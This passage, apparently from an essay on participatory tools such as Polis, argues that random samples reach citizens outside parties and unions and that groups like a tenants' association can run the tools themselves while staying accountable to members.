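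These tools can reach people whom organised groups leave out. Many citizens belong to no party or union, and a random sample gives them a chance to be heard that a meeting of activists does not. Leaders of organisations also set agendas and count votes, so they can become the real principals of their own members' decisions. Organised groups can also use the tools themselves. A tenants' association, for example, could run Polis, write its own opening statements and set the cut-off before anyone voted. Its committee would then be among the designers, and the tenants could vote the committee out.
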